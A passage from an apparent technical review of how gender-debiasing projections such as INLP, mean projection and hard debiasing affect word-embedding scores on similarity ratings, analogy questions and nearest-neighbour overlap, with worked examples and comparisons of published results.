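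This explanation is mostly right, but it doesn't account for the whole gain. Random projections alone score 0.042 lower than INLP, more than four times the standard deviation between runs (0.009). The first two rows can be compared directly because both edits remove 35 directions. Replacing one random direction with the difference between the male and female averages raises the score by 0.031. Each edit was run 500 times, so chance in the choice of directions can't explain the increase.

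Oddly, removing this one direction adds 0.031 in combination with random projections but only 0.012 on its own. Random projections may remove a lot of other variation, so that gender makes up a larger share of what remains and distorts the cosines more.

It is also unclear how many dimensions INLP removed. If its 35 rounds removed as many as 105, the first version might match INLP's score with more random projections. The published control scores cover only SimLex, so they don't show whether random projections would raise scores on the other lists.

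### What random projections do to gender associations

Haghighatkhah and colleagues used the same control for the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures how much closer one group of words lies to male names than another group does. These are the scores without any random projections:

| Edit | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.738 | 0.584 | 0.467 |
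| One round of INLP | 0.278 | 0.347 | 0.203 |
| Mean projection | 0.173 | 0.191 | 0.110 |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.008 | 0.084 | −0.310 |

(The scores are much smaller than the d values in the previous section, probably because they leave out the division by the standard deviation.)

Applying 34 random projections after mean projection gave the same average score for career and family as 35 rounds of INLP. The average score was slightly higher than INLP's for mathematics and arts, and close to zero for science and arts, where INLP had reversed the association. Random projections after eight rounds of INLP gave similar results.

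Random projections alone slightly increased the associations in most runs, so some step has to target gender to reduce them. The increase makes sense if random projections mostly remove things other than gender. Suppose they delete 36% of each vector's squared length but leave its gender component unchanged. Every vector is then 80% as long as before. A cosine divides by the lengths of both vectors, so the part of it that comes from gender grows by a factor of 1/0.64, or about 1.56.

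### Dominant components

The effect of removing dimensions depends on which ones are removed, so the reduction alone doesn't fully explain the SimLex gain. If 35 of the 300 dimensions were removed at random, with every direction equally likely, the expected dot product between any two words would be exactly 265/300 of the original. The order of the pairs would therefore stay the same apart from random shifts of about 0.02 in the cosines, which would, if anything, slightly lower the agreement with human ratings.

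For their control, Haghighatkhah and colleagues drew random directions by weighting the principal components of the word vectors by their variance. These directions were likely to lie close to those in which the vectors vary most, so removing them in effect tended to delete the dominant components of the embedding.

Mu and Viswanath reported in 2018 that word vectors share a large common vector and a few dominant directions. They improved scores on word-similarity tests by subtracting the common vector and projecting out the top components, about one for every hundred dimensions. They found that the top components partly reflect word frequency, which has little to do with meaning.

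A dominant component can distort the order of pairs in the following way. Suppose that two common words each have a cosine of 0.6 with a frequency direction, and that their cosine with each other is 0.50. A second pair consists of a common word (0.6) and a rare one (0.1), with a cosine of 0.45. Frequency contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to the first cosine and only 0.06 to the second. After projection, the formula for the new cosine gives

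(0.50 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.22 for the first pair, and

(0.45 − 0.06) / √(0.64 × 0.99) = 0.49 for the second.

The second pair is now clearly more similar than the first. If people also rate it as more similar, the projection has improved the embedding's score even though it removed information.

Results in *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) support this account. The study used LEACE to remove information about a text's source or language from document vectors computed by language models. One task was to find the summary of a Swiss court case in another language. With one model, the correct German or Italian counterpart ranked first in 17.5% of searches before the edit and 82.6% after it. Across the study's datasets, the improvement was larger where the first principal component explained more of the variance (correlation 0.79). For German and French summaries,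 this component separated the two languages almost perfectly. So removing an attribute helps a lot when it dominates the vectors and is irrelevant to the comparison.

Fan and colleagues also applied the same LEACE edits to eight standard tests of sentence similarity, which the edits weren't designed for. The correlations with human ratings stayed the same or rose very slightly. Removing gender from GloVe vectors seems closer to this case, since removing it alone barely affects the ratings. Fan and colleagues also tried deleting principal components instead of using LEACE. The results on their own tasks were positive but less consistent, and performance on the standard tests fell sharply, so deleting dominant components isn't always safe.

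It is less clear whether INLP deletes dominant components in its later rounds. Once little gender information is left, the classifier fits chance patterns in its training words, and the penalty on large weights influences which ones it uses. A strong penalty favours directions in which the vectors vary a lot, because even a small weight there has a large effect on the classifier's output. With a weak penalty, the classifier can equally use directions with little variation. Multiplying the top principal components by the released INLP matrix would show how much of each one survives. Another test would be to delete the top few components before running INLP. If INLP then no longer raised the similarity scores, the deletion of dominant components would explain most of the original gain.

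### When a projection lowers the scores

LEOPARD, which is designed to make the whole distributions of male-biased and female-biased words match, lowered agreement with human similarity ratings. Saillenfest and Lemberger report a WordSim correlation of 0.70 for the original GloVe vectors. It fell to 0.64 for the version that first applies LEACE and keeps 150 of the 300 dimensions, and to 0.45 for a version that skips LEACE and keeps 75. FaRM and KRaM, which edit the vectors with neural networks, scored 0.57 and 0.58.

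These scores come from only 196 word pairs. Saillenfest and Lemberger say they kept the pairs whose words were both in their 150,000-word vocabulary, but that vocabulary should contain nearly all of WordSim's words. Their count is close to the 203 pairs in the similarity part of WordSim, and their starting score of 0.70 matches the 0.695 that Ravfogel and colleagues found on that part. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore probably used the similarity part too, in which case INLP raised the score on it to about 0.80 and LEOPARD lowered it to 0.64.

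LEOPARD deleted 150 or 225 dimensions and INLP deleted at most 105, which may explain part of the contrast. A few dominant directions may carry mostly irrelevant variation, but deleting half the space or more will almost certainly remove meaning as well. The methods also choose directions differently. LEOPARD's choice is based on any difference between the two groups' distributions, and the groups differ in topic as well as gender. The scores of 0.64 and 0.45 don't isolate the effect of dimensions, because one version uses LEACE and the other doesn't. Running random projections that keep 150 and 75 dimensions would show how much of the loss comes from the number of dimensions deleted.

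### Sampling error and paired tests

A list of word pairs is a small sample of all the pairs that someone could have chosen, and another list of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For n pairs, the standard error of a correlation is roughly

(1 − ρ²) / √(n − 1).

The standard error of the original vectors' score is about 0.027 on SimLex and 0.036 on the similarity part of WordSim. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, so the SimLex score of 0.373 has an interval from 0.32 to 0.43.

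Comparing intervals like these is a poor way to judge an edit, because both scores come from the same word pairs. If a list happens to contain many pairs that are hard for GloVe, the scores before and after the edit will both be low, and the difference between them may hardly change. The standard error of the difference is

√(v₁ + v₂ − 2c),

where v₁ and v₂ are the squared standard errors of the two scores and c is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together. The more alike the two sets of cosines are, the larger c is and the smaller the error.

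Mean projection raises the SimLex score by 0.012. The standard error of this difference would be about 0.04 if the scores before and after were independent. It is about 0.009 if the old and new cosines correlate at 0.95 across the word pairs, and about 0.004 if they correlate at 0.99. The gain could therefore be one to three standard errors. Even if the gain is real, it is too small to matter in practice.

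INLP's gain on SimLex is more than three standard errors, even treating the scores as independent. The gains on the other three lists are about two standard errors by this crude method. A paired test would probably give stronger results, and all four scores moved in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. LEOPARD's drop from 0.70 to 0.64 is less certain. On 196 pairs, it is about two standard errors if the old and new cosines correlate at 0.8, and about two and a half if they correlate at 0.9. The drop to 0.45 is too large to be sampling error.

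The bootstrap is an easy way to run a paired test of whether removing the gender direction changes the correlation with human ratings. A program draws 999 pairs at random, with repeats allowed, from the 999 in SimLex and computes the difference between the correlations before and after removal. It repeats this several thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, chance in the selection of pairs is unlikely to explain the change. The test can still be too optimistic because some words occur in several pairs. In WordSim, for example, an unusual vector for *dollar* affects at least four pairs.

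Haghighatkhah and colleagues' 500 runs with random projections all use the same 999 word pairs, so their intervals show how much the score depends on the random directions, but not how much it would vary with a different list of words.

### Disagreement among raters

The ratings contain errors too. Asaadi, Mohammad and Kiritchenko (2019) note in *Big BiRD* that rating scales lead to inconsistent annotations. One person may give a word pair a 6 and another an 8, and the same person may give different ratings on different days. The complete WordSim list also joins two sets rated by separate groups, and one group may have given higher scores than the other.

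Averaging removes much of this noise. WordSim includes 30 noun pairs from a 1991 study by Miller and Charles, and its average ratings for those pairs correlate at 0.95 with the original ones. That is reassuring, but the pairs range from near-synonyms to unrelated words, so they are easier to rank consistently than a typical set.

Noise in the ratings lowers every score by about the same proportion. If the averages from two separate groups of raters correlate at 0.9, a correlation that would be 0.50 with perfect ratings shrinks to 0.50 × √0.9 = 0.47. This affects scores before and after a projection equally, so noise can't explain INLP's gain, but it does make small differences harder to detect.

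Researchers often treat the agreement between raters as an upper limit on an embedding's score. Hill and colleagues report that the best models had already reached this limit on WordSim but were well below it on SimLex. The limit isn't strict, because an embedding can agree with the average of 16 people's ratings more closely than any one of them does. SimLex still leaves more room for a real improvement to show, and INLP's gain was largest there.

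### Gender bias in the ratings

People's ratings may contain gender stereotypes. An embedding with the same stereotypes would then score higher, and removing them would lower its score even if word meaning survived. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, found examples in MEN, a list of 3,000 word pairs whose raters compared two pairs at a time. *Sexy* is rated higher with *lady* and *girl* than with *man* and *guy*. They also found several lists in which *soldier* has high ratings with masculine words but is never paired with feminine words.

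To correct for this, they created balanced versions of six lists. For each pair with a gendered word, they added a pair with the corresponding word of the opposite gender and copied the human rating. If a list contains *baby* and *mother*, the balanced version also contains *baby* and *father* with the same rating. They would have preferred to collect new ratings, but this would have been expensive, and the new ratings might not have been consistent with the old ones.

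The table shows their Spearman correlations for GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, before and after hard debiasing.

| List | Pairs: original, balanced | GloVe: original, balanced | Hard debiasing: original, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 999, 1,043 | 0.347, 0.359 | 0.350, 0.361 |
| WordSim-353 | 353, 366 | 0.616, 0.629 | 0.617, 0.631 |
| MTurk-771 | 771, 784 | 0.649, 0.639 | 0.651, 0.641 |
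| MEN | 3,000, 3,122 | 0.730, 0.726 | 0.728, 0.725 |

Balancing changes the scores by about 0.01 or less, and by nearly the same amount with and without debiasing. On either version of these lists, the scores with and without debiasing differ by at most 0.003. Removing one gender direction with hard debiasing therefore leaves the similarity scores almost unchanged, as it does with mean projection and R-LACE.

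Kaneko and Bollegala also tested their own method, a neural network that tries to remove stereotypes while keeping the gender of words like *mother*. On GloVe, its balanced scores were slightly below those of the unedited vectors on all four lists in the table, including 0.350 on SimLex and 0.610 on WordSim. They call the results comparable, which is reasonable for differences this small.

The copied ratings are a weak point of the balanced lists. Copying a rating assumes that people would consider *baby* as close to *father* as to *mother*, which may be the right standard for an unbiased embedding but isn't a measurement of human judgment. It also gives projection a small advantage, because an edit that makes *father* and *mother* nearly identical also makes their cosines with *baby* nearly identical, like the copied ratings.

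Haghighatkhah and colleagues went through SimLex by hand and found only 62 pairs, about 6% of the list, in which at least one word has an explicitly gendered meaning. A projection could badly distort these pairs without much effect on the overall score, so neither the original nor the balanced lists are a good test of how it affects gendered words. Computing the correlation separately for the 62 pairs and the other 937 would help to show the effect on each group, though the standard error for the 62 pairs would be around 0.1.

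## Analogy accuracy

Analogy questions test the differences between word vectors, whereas similarity ratings test how close two words are. Removing a direction by projection changes the vector differences directly. Overall analogy accuracy often stays almost the same after hard debiasing, but errors on questions about gendered words can double or triple.

### The vector-arithmetic rule

To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", a program computes b − a + c and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. For "man is to king as woman is to what?" it computes *king* − *man* + *woman*, and the expected answer is *queen*. If all vectors have length 1, the program is choosing the word d that maximizes

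cos(d, *king*) − cos(d, *man*) + cos(d, *woman*).

A good answer is therefore close to *king* and *woman* but far from *man*.

For the question "a is to b as c is to what?", the program picks the word whose vector is closest to b − a + c, excluding a, b and c. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that one of these three words would otherwise often be the answer, because b − a + c tends to lie closest to it. With that word excluded, the answer is often a near-synonym of it.

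Analogy accuracy is the share of questions for which the top answer is exactly the expected word, so a synonym counts as wrong.

### Three question sets

The Google set has 19,544 questions. Of these, 8,869 are semantic ("Paris is to France as Tokyo is to what?") and 10,675 are syntactic, on topics such as plurals and verb forms. The Microsoft Research (MSR) set has about 8,000 questions, all syntactic. The SemEval set covers 79 relations and tests how well a program measures how strongly word pairs share a relation.

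Few questions in the Google set depend on gender. Its family category has 506 questions, made by combining each of 23 pairs, such as *boy* and *girl*, with the other 22. These are 2.6% of the total, so an edit that made every family answer wrong would lower the overall score by at most 2.6 percentage points.

### Scores before and after

| Study | Edit | Question set | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
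| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Hard debiasing | MSR | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Softer variant | MSR | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala | Hard debiasing | Google | 70.3 | 70.7 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala | Hard debiasing | MSR | 53.8 | 54.4 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala | Hard debiasing | SemEval | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Dev and Phillips | Hard debiasing | Google | 62.3 | 56.1 |
| Dev and Phillips | Projection, direction from word pairs | Google | 62.3 | 56.5 |
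| Dev and Phillips | Projection, direction from first names | Google | 62.3 | 58.4 |

The unchanged MSR score from 2016 is weak evidence that word meaning survived, because the MSR questions all test grammar. The score can't show whether the embedding still distinguishes *uncle* from *aunt*.

Kaneko and Bollegala also tested GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe that Zhao and colleagues trained to keep gender in one coordinate. It scored 68.6% on the Google set and 51.5% on MSR, slightly below ordinary GloVe. Zhao and colleagues trained these vectors from scratch with a different objective, so a projection can't have caused the lower scores. Kaneko and Bollegala's own gender-preserving method scored 69.9% on the Google set.

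Dev and Phillips found much larger losses. Projecting the word-pair direction out of every vector lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, or about 1,130 questions if they used the whole Google set. They describe this set as free of bias, but the family questions require gender, so some loss is expected. However, there are only 506 family questions, so more than half of the net loss must come from questions that don't involve gender. This is surprising, because the same edit lowered the correlation with SimLex only from 0.324 to 0.321. A breakdown by category would help explain it.

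Dev and Phillips's result for hard debiasing may reflect an error. They describe an equalising step that places each pair of words at its offset from the average of all pairs, whereas the original method uses the pair's own average. If their program did the same, it would have moved words like *mother* and *father* far from related words. This could also explain why their WordSim correlation fell from 0.637 to 0.537 after hard debiasing, while Kaneko and Bollegala found no loss.

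Other methods also give mixed results. *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2021), which uses dictionary definitions to decide what to remove, reports higher analogy accuracy after debiasing for GloVe but lower accuracy for word2vec and fastText.

### Why gendered questions are different

A projection preserves every exact analogy. Suppose that b − a = d − c. A projection P is linear, so

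Pb − Pa = P(b − a) = P(d − c) = Pd − Pc.

The same is true of LEACE, because the average word vector in its formula cancels when one word's vector is subtracted from another's. Real analogies are only approximate, so a projection can still change an answer by bringing a wrong word closer to b − a + c than the right one. Removing a single gender direction should rarely change answers to questions about capitals or verb forms, because the words involved usually have small components along that direction.

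For gendered questions, the projection removes the very difference that the question asks about. Suppose that *man* and *woman* differ only along the gender direction g, so that *woman* = *man* + k·g for some number k. The projection deletes k·g, the two words get the same vector, and

*king*' − *man*' + *woman*' = *king*'.

The program now looks for the word closest to *king*, excluding the three words in the question, so it returns *queen* only if that is the closest remaining word.

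In the following invented example, the four coordinates stand for gender, being a person, royalty and everything else:

- *man* = (−1, 2, 0, 0) and *woman* = (1, 2, 0, 0)
- *king* = (−1, 2, 3, 0) and *queen* = (1, 2, 3, 1)
- *prince* = (−1, 2, 3, 0.5)

Before the projection, *king* − *man* + *woman* = (1, 2, 3, 0). Projecting out gender deletes the first coordinate of every vector, which leaves (2, 3, 0). These are the cosines with each candidate:

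| Candidate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *queen* | 0.966 | 0.964 |
| *prince* | 0.850 | 0.991 |
| *king* (excluded) | 0.857 | 1.000 |

Removing the gender direction changes the answer to "man is to king as woman is to what?" from *queen* to *prince*. *Queen* is about as close to the target as before, but being male no longer lowers the similarity of *prince*, which is closer than *queen* to *king* in other respects.

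The projection doesn't always cause an error. If the last coordinate of *queen* were 0, its projected vector would be identical to that of *king*, so *queen* would be the answer, with a cosine of 1. This would count as correct even though the vectors no longer distinguish male from female. Swapping *man* and *woman* in the question shows the problem. With the original vectors, "woman is to king as man is to what?" gives *prince*, but after the projection both versions of the question give the vector *king*', so they must have the same answer.

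### Analogies that should keep their gender

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, scored the 506 family questions separately. They trained word2vec vectors on the Gigaword news corpus and on Wikipedia, then applied several versions of hard debiasing. Even with the best version, the error rate rose from 9.3% to 27.1% on Gigaword and from 8.7% to 18.8% on Wikipedia. They conclude that hard debiasing seems to remove too much gender information.

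These losses would barely change the usual scores. The Gigaword result means about 90 more wrong answers, which would lower accuracy on the whole Google set by less than half a percentage point. The Wikipedia loss would lower it by about a quarter of a point. A small gain on other questions could easily offset such a loss, so the slight rise in Kaneko and Bollegala's total doesn't show that accuracy on family analogies was preserved. The damage didn't show up in the SimLex scores either. Two of the three versions of hard debiasing slightly improved the SimLex correlation, in one case from 0.385 to 0.395 on Gigaword.

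Hard debiasing does surprisingly badly here, given that it was designed to keep these analogies. After equalising, the two words of a pair differ only along g, so *woman* − *man* and *queen* − *king* are exactly parallel. But equalising applies only to the 52 listed pairs. Any other gendered word loses its gender component if the classifier fails to identify it as gender-specific.

Suppose that the classifier missed *nephew* and *niece*. The question "boy is to girl as nephew is to what?" then leads to *nephew* + 2s·g, where 2s is the distance between *boy* and *girl* after equalising and g points towards female. The score of a candidate d, up to a constant factor, is

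d·*nephew* + 2s(d·g).

*Niece* now has no component along g, so the second term adds nothing to its score, but it still raises the scores of female words that kept their gender component. If s = 0.4, *niece* might score 0.8 for its similarity to *nephew*, while *aunt* might score 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.92 and be chosen instead. A missed pair can therefore give worse analogy results under hard debiasing than if the projection had covered every word.

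This may explain part of the increase in errors. Hall Maudslay and colleagues' classifier produced a list of 2,141 gender-specific words for Gigaword and 7,146 for Wikipedia, and the error rate was higher with the shorter list. The two corpora differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared hard debiasing with methods that edit the training text. Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of the corpus with gendered words swapped, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also appears as "the man cleaned the kitchen". Vectors trained on this text produced fewer errors on family analogies than the original vectors, perhaps because stereotypes had caused some of the original errors. The drawback is having to retrain the vectors.

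SemBias, by Zhao and colleagues, is another test. Each item has four word pairs: one that differs in gender by definition (*waiter* and *waitress*), one stereotyped pair (*doctor* and *nurse*) and two unrelated to gender. The program picks the pair whose vector difference has the highest cosine similarity with *he* − *she*. Kaneko and Bollegala report results for all 440 items and for the 40 items built from two definitional pairs not used as seed words in training.

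| Vectors | All items: definitional, stereotyped (%) | 40 items: definitional, stereotyped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2, 10.9 | 57.5, 20.0 |
| Hard debiasing | 84.1, 9.5 | 25.0, 47.5 |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7, 1.4 | 75.0, 15.0 |

Hard debiasing looks like an improvement on all items, but on the 40 items it picks the definitional pair only 25% of the time, the same as random guessing among four pairs, and the stereotyped pair almost half the time. The 40 items use only two definitional pairs, which is a very small sample. If the classifier missed the words in those pairs, the projection would have removed their gender component, leaving nothing for the test to detect.

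Removing more than the gender direction may lower analogy accuracy further. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) first remove a dominant component related to word frequency and then apply hard debiasing. They did this because they found that frequency distorts gender differences. When they repeated the sentences containing *boy* in the training text, the length of *boy* − *girl* changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* − *woman*. They report that their method doesn't reduce the quality of the vectors on analogy and categorisation tests. However, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reports that Double-Hard Debias picks the definitional pair in only 32% of SemBias items, against 73% for ordinary hard debiasing.

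### How much analogies prove

The derivation above points to a general weakness of analogy tests. If b − a is short compared with c, the search mostly returns words near c, and it can be correct just because the expected answer is c's nearest neighbour. Tal Linzen raised this problem in 2016, and Rogers and colleagues argued in 2017 that the vector-arithmetic rule depends too much on how similar the words already are.

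A simple control is to answer every question with the nearest neighbour of c, ignoring a and b. If the analogy rule scores no higher than this control on family questions after a projection, the difference between the vectors for *boy* and *girl* no longer improves its accuracy.

Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers creates a second problem, especially when researchers use analogies to measure bias. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' example, "he is to doctor as she is to what?" gives *nurse* with the original vectors and *physician* after hard debiasing. The obvious unbiased answer, *doctor*, isn't allowed. Nissim and colleagues criticised this restriction in 2020 because it forces a program to return a different occupation for women even if the same one ranks highest.

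The answer *physician* is also less informative than it looks, because hard debiasing sets every gender-neutral word's component along g to zero. Adding *she* − *he* to *doctor* therefore doesn't change how those words rank, and the program returns the neutral word closest to *doctor* unless a gendered word scores higher.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated analogies by searching for pairs of words whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction as *she* − *he*. They considered only pairs of words that were fairly close together, because otherwise *her* would have been the best partner for almost any word. Crowd workers judged the top 150 pairs. After hard debiasing, the share that most workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, while the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. The ordinary vector-arithmetic rule produced many pairs with no clear connection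 to gender, such as *thousands* and *tens*.

Analogy accuracy may also not predict how useful an embedding is. *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* cites Schluter (2018), who questions both the usual procedure for the analogy test and its correlation with performance on other tasks.

Analogies aren't just an artefact of the analogy test. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski and Bahri, 2025) presents a mathematical model of why they arise from the statistics of which words occur together. The model also explains why an analogy persists even if every word pair that illustrates it is removed from the training text. This suggests that the relation between *king* and *queen* depends on patterns across many other words.

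Analogy tests are more reliable for comparing two versions of the same embedding than for judging a single embedding. Flaws in the questions affect both versions, so a large drop in accuracy after the edit is a sign that it disturbed the relations between words. If overall accuracy stays about the same, that is much weaker evidence that the relations are intact.

### Coherence and quality tests

Dev and Phillips introduced two related measures of gender bias. The Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) ranks occupations by their cosine with the average of some male words, ranks them again using the average of the matching female words, and computes Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical. The Embedding Quality Test (EQT) measures how often the answer to a question such as "man is to woman as doctor is to what?" is a plural or synonym of the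 same occupation.

In Dev and Phillips' experiment, projecting out the word-pair direction raised the ECT from 0.798 to 0.996 and the EQT from 0.128 to 0.283. The higher EQT fits the derivation above. Once *man* and *woman* nearly coincide, the answer to the analogy is the nearest neighbour of *doctor*, which is often a synonym or plural. The score remains low partly because the test's synonym lists are incomplete and it counts *nurse* and *chair* as equally wrong.

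In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) use both tests to measure how well meaning survives debiasing. They remove directions for warmth and competence instead of a gender direction. According to the stereotype content model, a theory in psychology, people judge social groups on these two dimensions. Each direction is the first principal component of the differences between 15 pairs of opposites, such as *able* and *unable*. They apply the edits to gender terms, race terms and more than 1,600 combinations of the two, represented by adding the two vectors or joining them end to end.

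Their ECT compares the identity terms' rankings by cosine similarity to warmth and competence words before and after the edit, so a high score means that the edit changed the rankings little. In the original ECT, a high score instead means that male and female terms have similar associations in the edited vectors.

These are the scores after linear projection:

| Embedding | Gender terms: ECT, EQT | Combined terms (added): ECT, EQT |
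|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.958, 0.045 | 0.998, 0.029 |
| GloVe | 0.940, 0.229 | 0.999, 0.118 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 0.865, 0.106 | 0.998, 0.143 |

Kocadag and colleagues conclude that the edits largely preserve meaning. The ECT supports this for the rankings it measures, but the EQT doesn't show whether analogies survived, because Kocadag and colleagues give no EQT for their own vectors before the edit. The only earlier scores they show come from *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022), which used different identity terms. In that paper, the EQT for gender on word2vec fell from 0.075 to 0.073 after a projection along warmth and competence. Kocadag and colleagues also paired identity terms at random, so many of their analogies may have no sensible answer.

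### Missing scores for classifier directions

There seem to be no published analogy scores for vectors edited with INLP, mean projection, R-LACE or LEACE. Researchers have mostly tested these methods with similarity ratings. For example, Saillenfest and Lemberger report that LEACE lowered GloVe's WordSim correlation from 0.70 to 0.69. Kaneko and colleagues compared INLP with hard debiasing on similarity ratings and a grammatical labelling task. The evidence on analogies therefore comes almost entirely from tests of gender directions based on word pairs or names.

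Dev and Phillips' projection along first names is probably the closest substitute for mean projection, because its direction is also a difference between two group averages. It lowered accuracy on the Google set by 3.9 points, compared with 5.8 for the word-pair direction. Removing the name-based direction leaves part of the word-pair direction in place, so some gendered analogies may survive. The same could be true of mean projection, R-LACE and LEACE, whose directions come from thousands of words rather than from pairs like *he* and *she*.

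INLP's effect on analogies is harder to predict because its 35 rounds remove many more dimensions. According to Korchinski and Bahri, analogies already appear in the dominant components of the matrix that records how often words occur together, and become clearer as more components are added, up to a point. If INLP deletes dominant components, it could damage analogies even while improving agreement with similarity ratings. But Wang and colleagues note that Mu and Viswanath improved analogy accuracy by removing a few dominant components. Running the Google analogy questions on the released INLP vectors, with a separate score for the family category, would show which effect is larger.

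## Nearest neighbours and words whose meaning includes gender

Similarity ratings and analogy questions test only the words that someone has put on a list. Neighbour overlap works for any word in the vocabulary and needs no human ratings. A word's nearest neighbours are the words whose vectors have the highest cosines with its own. If a program finds the k nearest neighbours of a word before and after an edit,

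overlap = (number of words on both lists) / k.

In the GloVe vectors, the three nearest neighbours of *finals* are *semifinals*, *playoffs* and *championship*. After mean projection, *semifinal* replaces *championship*, so the overlap is 2/3.

The measure treats the original list of neighbours as correct, so replacing *championship* with *semifinal* counts as a loss even though *semifinal* is hardly a worse neighbour. It also ignores the order of the neighbours and everything beyond the first k. When many words have nearly the same cosine similarity to the target word, a tiny shift can replace several neighbours.

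### Neighbours of random words

Ravfogel and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words and of some given names, before and after 35 rounds of INLP. Haghighatkhah and colleagues added the neighbours after mean projection to this comparison and counted the changes.

| Words | Neighbours | Changed by mean projection | Changed by INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 random words | 120 | 8 (7%) | 43 (36%) |
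| Given names | 66 | 24 (36%) | 56 (85%) |

(The published list has 23 names, but the counts match the first 22, without *Mike*. For the random words, the lists show one more change for each method than the counts do.)

Ravfogel and colleagues call INLP's effect on the random words minimal, but a third of the neighbours changed. Many of the new neighbours are at least as good as the old ones. *Couch* loses *sitting* and *bed* and gains *couches* and *loveseat*. *Aerospace* loses *engineering* and *automotive* and gains *aeronautics* and *aeronautical*. *Initial* gains two misspellings of itself, *intial* and *inital*. In these cases, words that mean nearly the same thing replace words that are only associated. SimLex-999 measures this kind of similarity, and INLP's score rose more on it than on the other lists. A few changes are clearly worse. *Perpetual*, for example, loses *eternal* and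 gains *datejust*, a model of Rolex watch.

The random sample includes *Becky*, *Chloe* and *himself*, which account for four of mean projection's changes. For the other 37 words, mean projection replaced only about one neighbour in twenty.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the SimLex and association tests with random projections, but not the neighbour counts, so it is unclear how many of INLP's 43 changes come from removing gender and how many from removing dimensions.

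### Given names

| Name | Original neighbours | After mean projection | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robert* | *Richard, William, James* | *Richard, William, James* | *Pattinson, McCammon, blacksportsonline* |
| *Sophia* | *Anna, Lydia, Julia* | *Hagia, Antipolis, Sofia* | *Hagia, Antipolis, Topkapi* |
| *Joseph* | *Francis, Charles, Thomas* | *Mary, Francis, Charles* | *Joesph, dreamcoat, Abboud* |
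| *John* | *James, William, Paul* | *James, William, Mary* | *Deere, scatman, Betjeman* |

Ravfogel and colleagues note that, among a name's nearest neighbours, INLP tends to replace given names with family names, which are gender-neutral, or with places connected to the name, such as Hagia Sophia in Istanbul. They don't treat this as damage.

But removing gender alone should have a different effect. Suppose that *Robert* and *Richard* both have a cosine of 0.3 with the gender direction and *Mary* has −0.3, and that *Robert* has a cosine of 0.70 with *Richard* and 0.55 with *Mary*. After the projection, these become

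(0.70 − 0.09) / 0.91 = 0.67 for *Richard*, and

(0.55 + 0.09) / 0.91 = 0.70 for *Mary*.

*Robert* should therefore gain women's names as neighbours. Mean projection partly fits this pattern, since 14 of its 24 new neighbours are given names and five of those belong to the other gender. With INLP, 46 of the 56 new neighbours aren't regularly spelled given names. *Robert* moves away from *Richard* without moving next to *Mary*, which suggests that INLP also removed something that men's and women's names have in common.

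The neutral class is a likely cause, because recognising first names helps a classifier pick out words that aren't neutral. Once INLP removes that information, the strongest remaining links are to words that often follow the name in text. Running INLP with only the male and female classes and listing the neighbours again would test this explanation.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues argue that a well-targeted edit should change the neighbours of gendered words and leave those of the random words alone. By that standard, the edit is meant to put *Mary* next to *Joseph*. But it does damage when *Robert* loses every ordinary first name among its neighbours, at least for a program that needs to recognise names.

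### Removing more directions

When Kresin and colleagues removed principal components of the pair differences one at a time, they also tracked neighbour overlap and displacement (the average distance between a word's original and edited vectors). Displacement rose steadily in GloVe, word2vec and FastText, while overlap declined.

The rise in displacement is a mathematical certainty. If a projection removes the perpendicular unit directions u₁ to uₖ, the vector v moves by

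√((v·u₁)² + … + (v·uₖ)²),

and another direction can only add to the sum. For scale, deleting 10 random directions from a 300-dimensional vector of length 1 moves it by about 0.18, and deleting 35 moves it by about 0.34.

The fall in overlap is more informative than the distance moved, because a word can move further without changing its neighbours. Removing the first component had already brought direct bias near zero, so the later removals changed words' neighbours while barely reducing bias by that measure. Kresin and colleagues rescale their curves and give no absolute values, so their results can't be compared with the counts for INLP.

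Saillenfest and Lemberger report an average overlap of 0.76 for the rank-150 version of LEOPARD, which keeps 150 dimensions, compared with 0.67 for FaRM and 0.62 for KRaM. These figures are not directly comparable with INLP's three-neighbour lists, because k here is half the dataset, or about 11,000 words. Two random lists of that size would overlap by 0.50, so 0.76 is about halfway between chance and no change.

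Some of that loss is intended, because hiding gender has to break up groups of words that share a gender bias. About two thirds of the 21,996 words in the dataset lean male or female, and before the edit, the half of the words nearest to a male-biased word probably includes a disproportionate number of other male-biased words.

With so many neighbours, the measure is also too coarse to detect some serious damage. The version of LEOPARD that keeps 75 dimensions has almost the same overlap, 0.75, but agrees much less closely with human similarity ratings. An orthogonal projection that deletes half the dimensions or more can't strictly preserve the local structure of the embedding, although Saillenfest and Lemberger say that orthogonal projections do.

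### Exempting gendered words or projecting everything

Mean projection changes the closest neighbour of *himself* from *him* to *herself*. This suits a program that screens job applications, but it could harm one that must work out whom a pronoun refers to.

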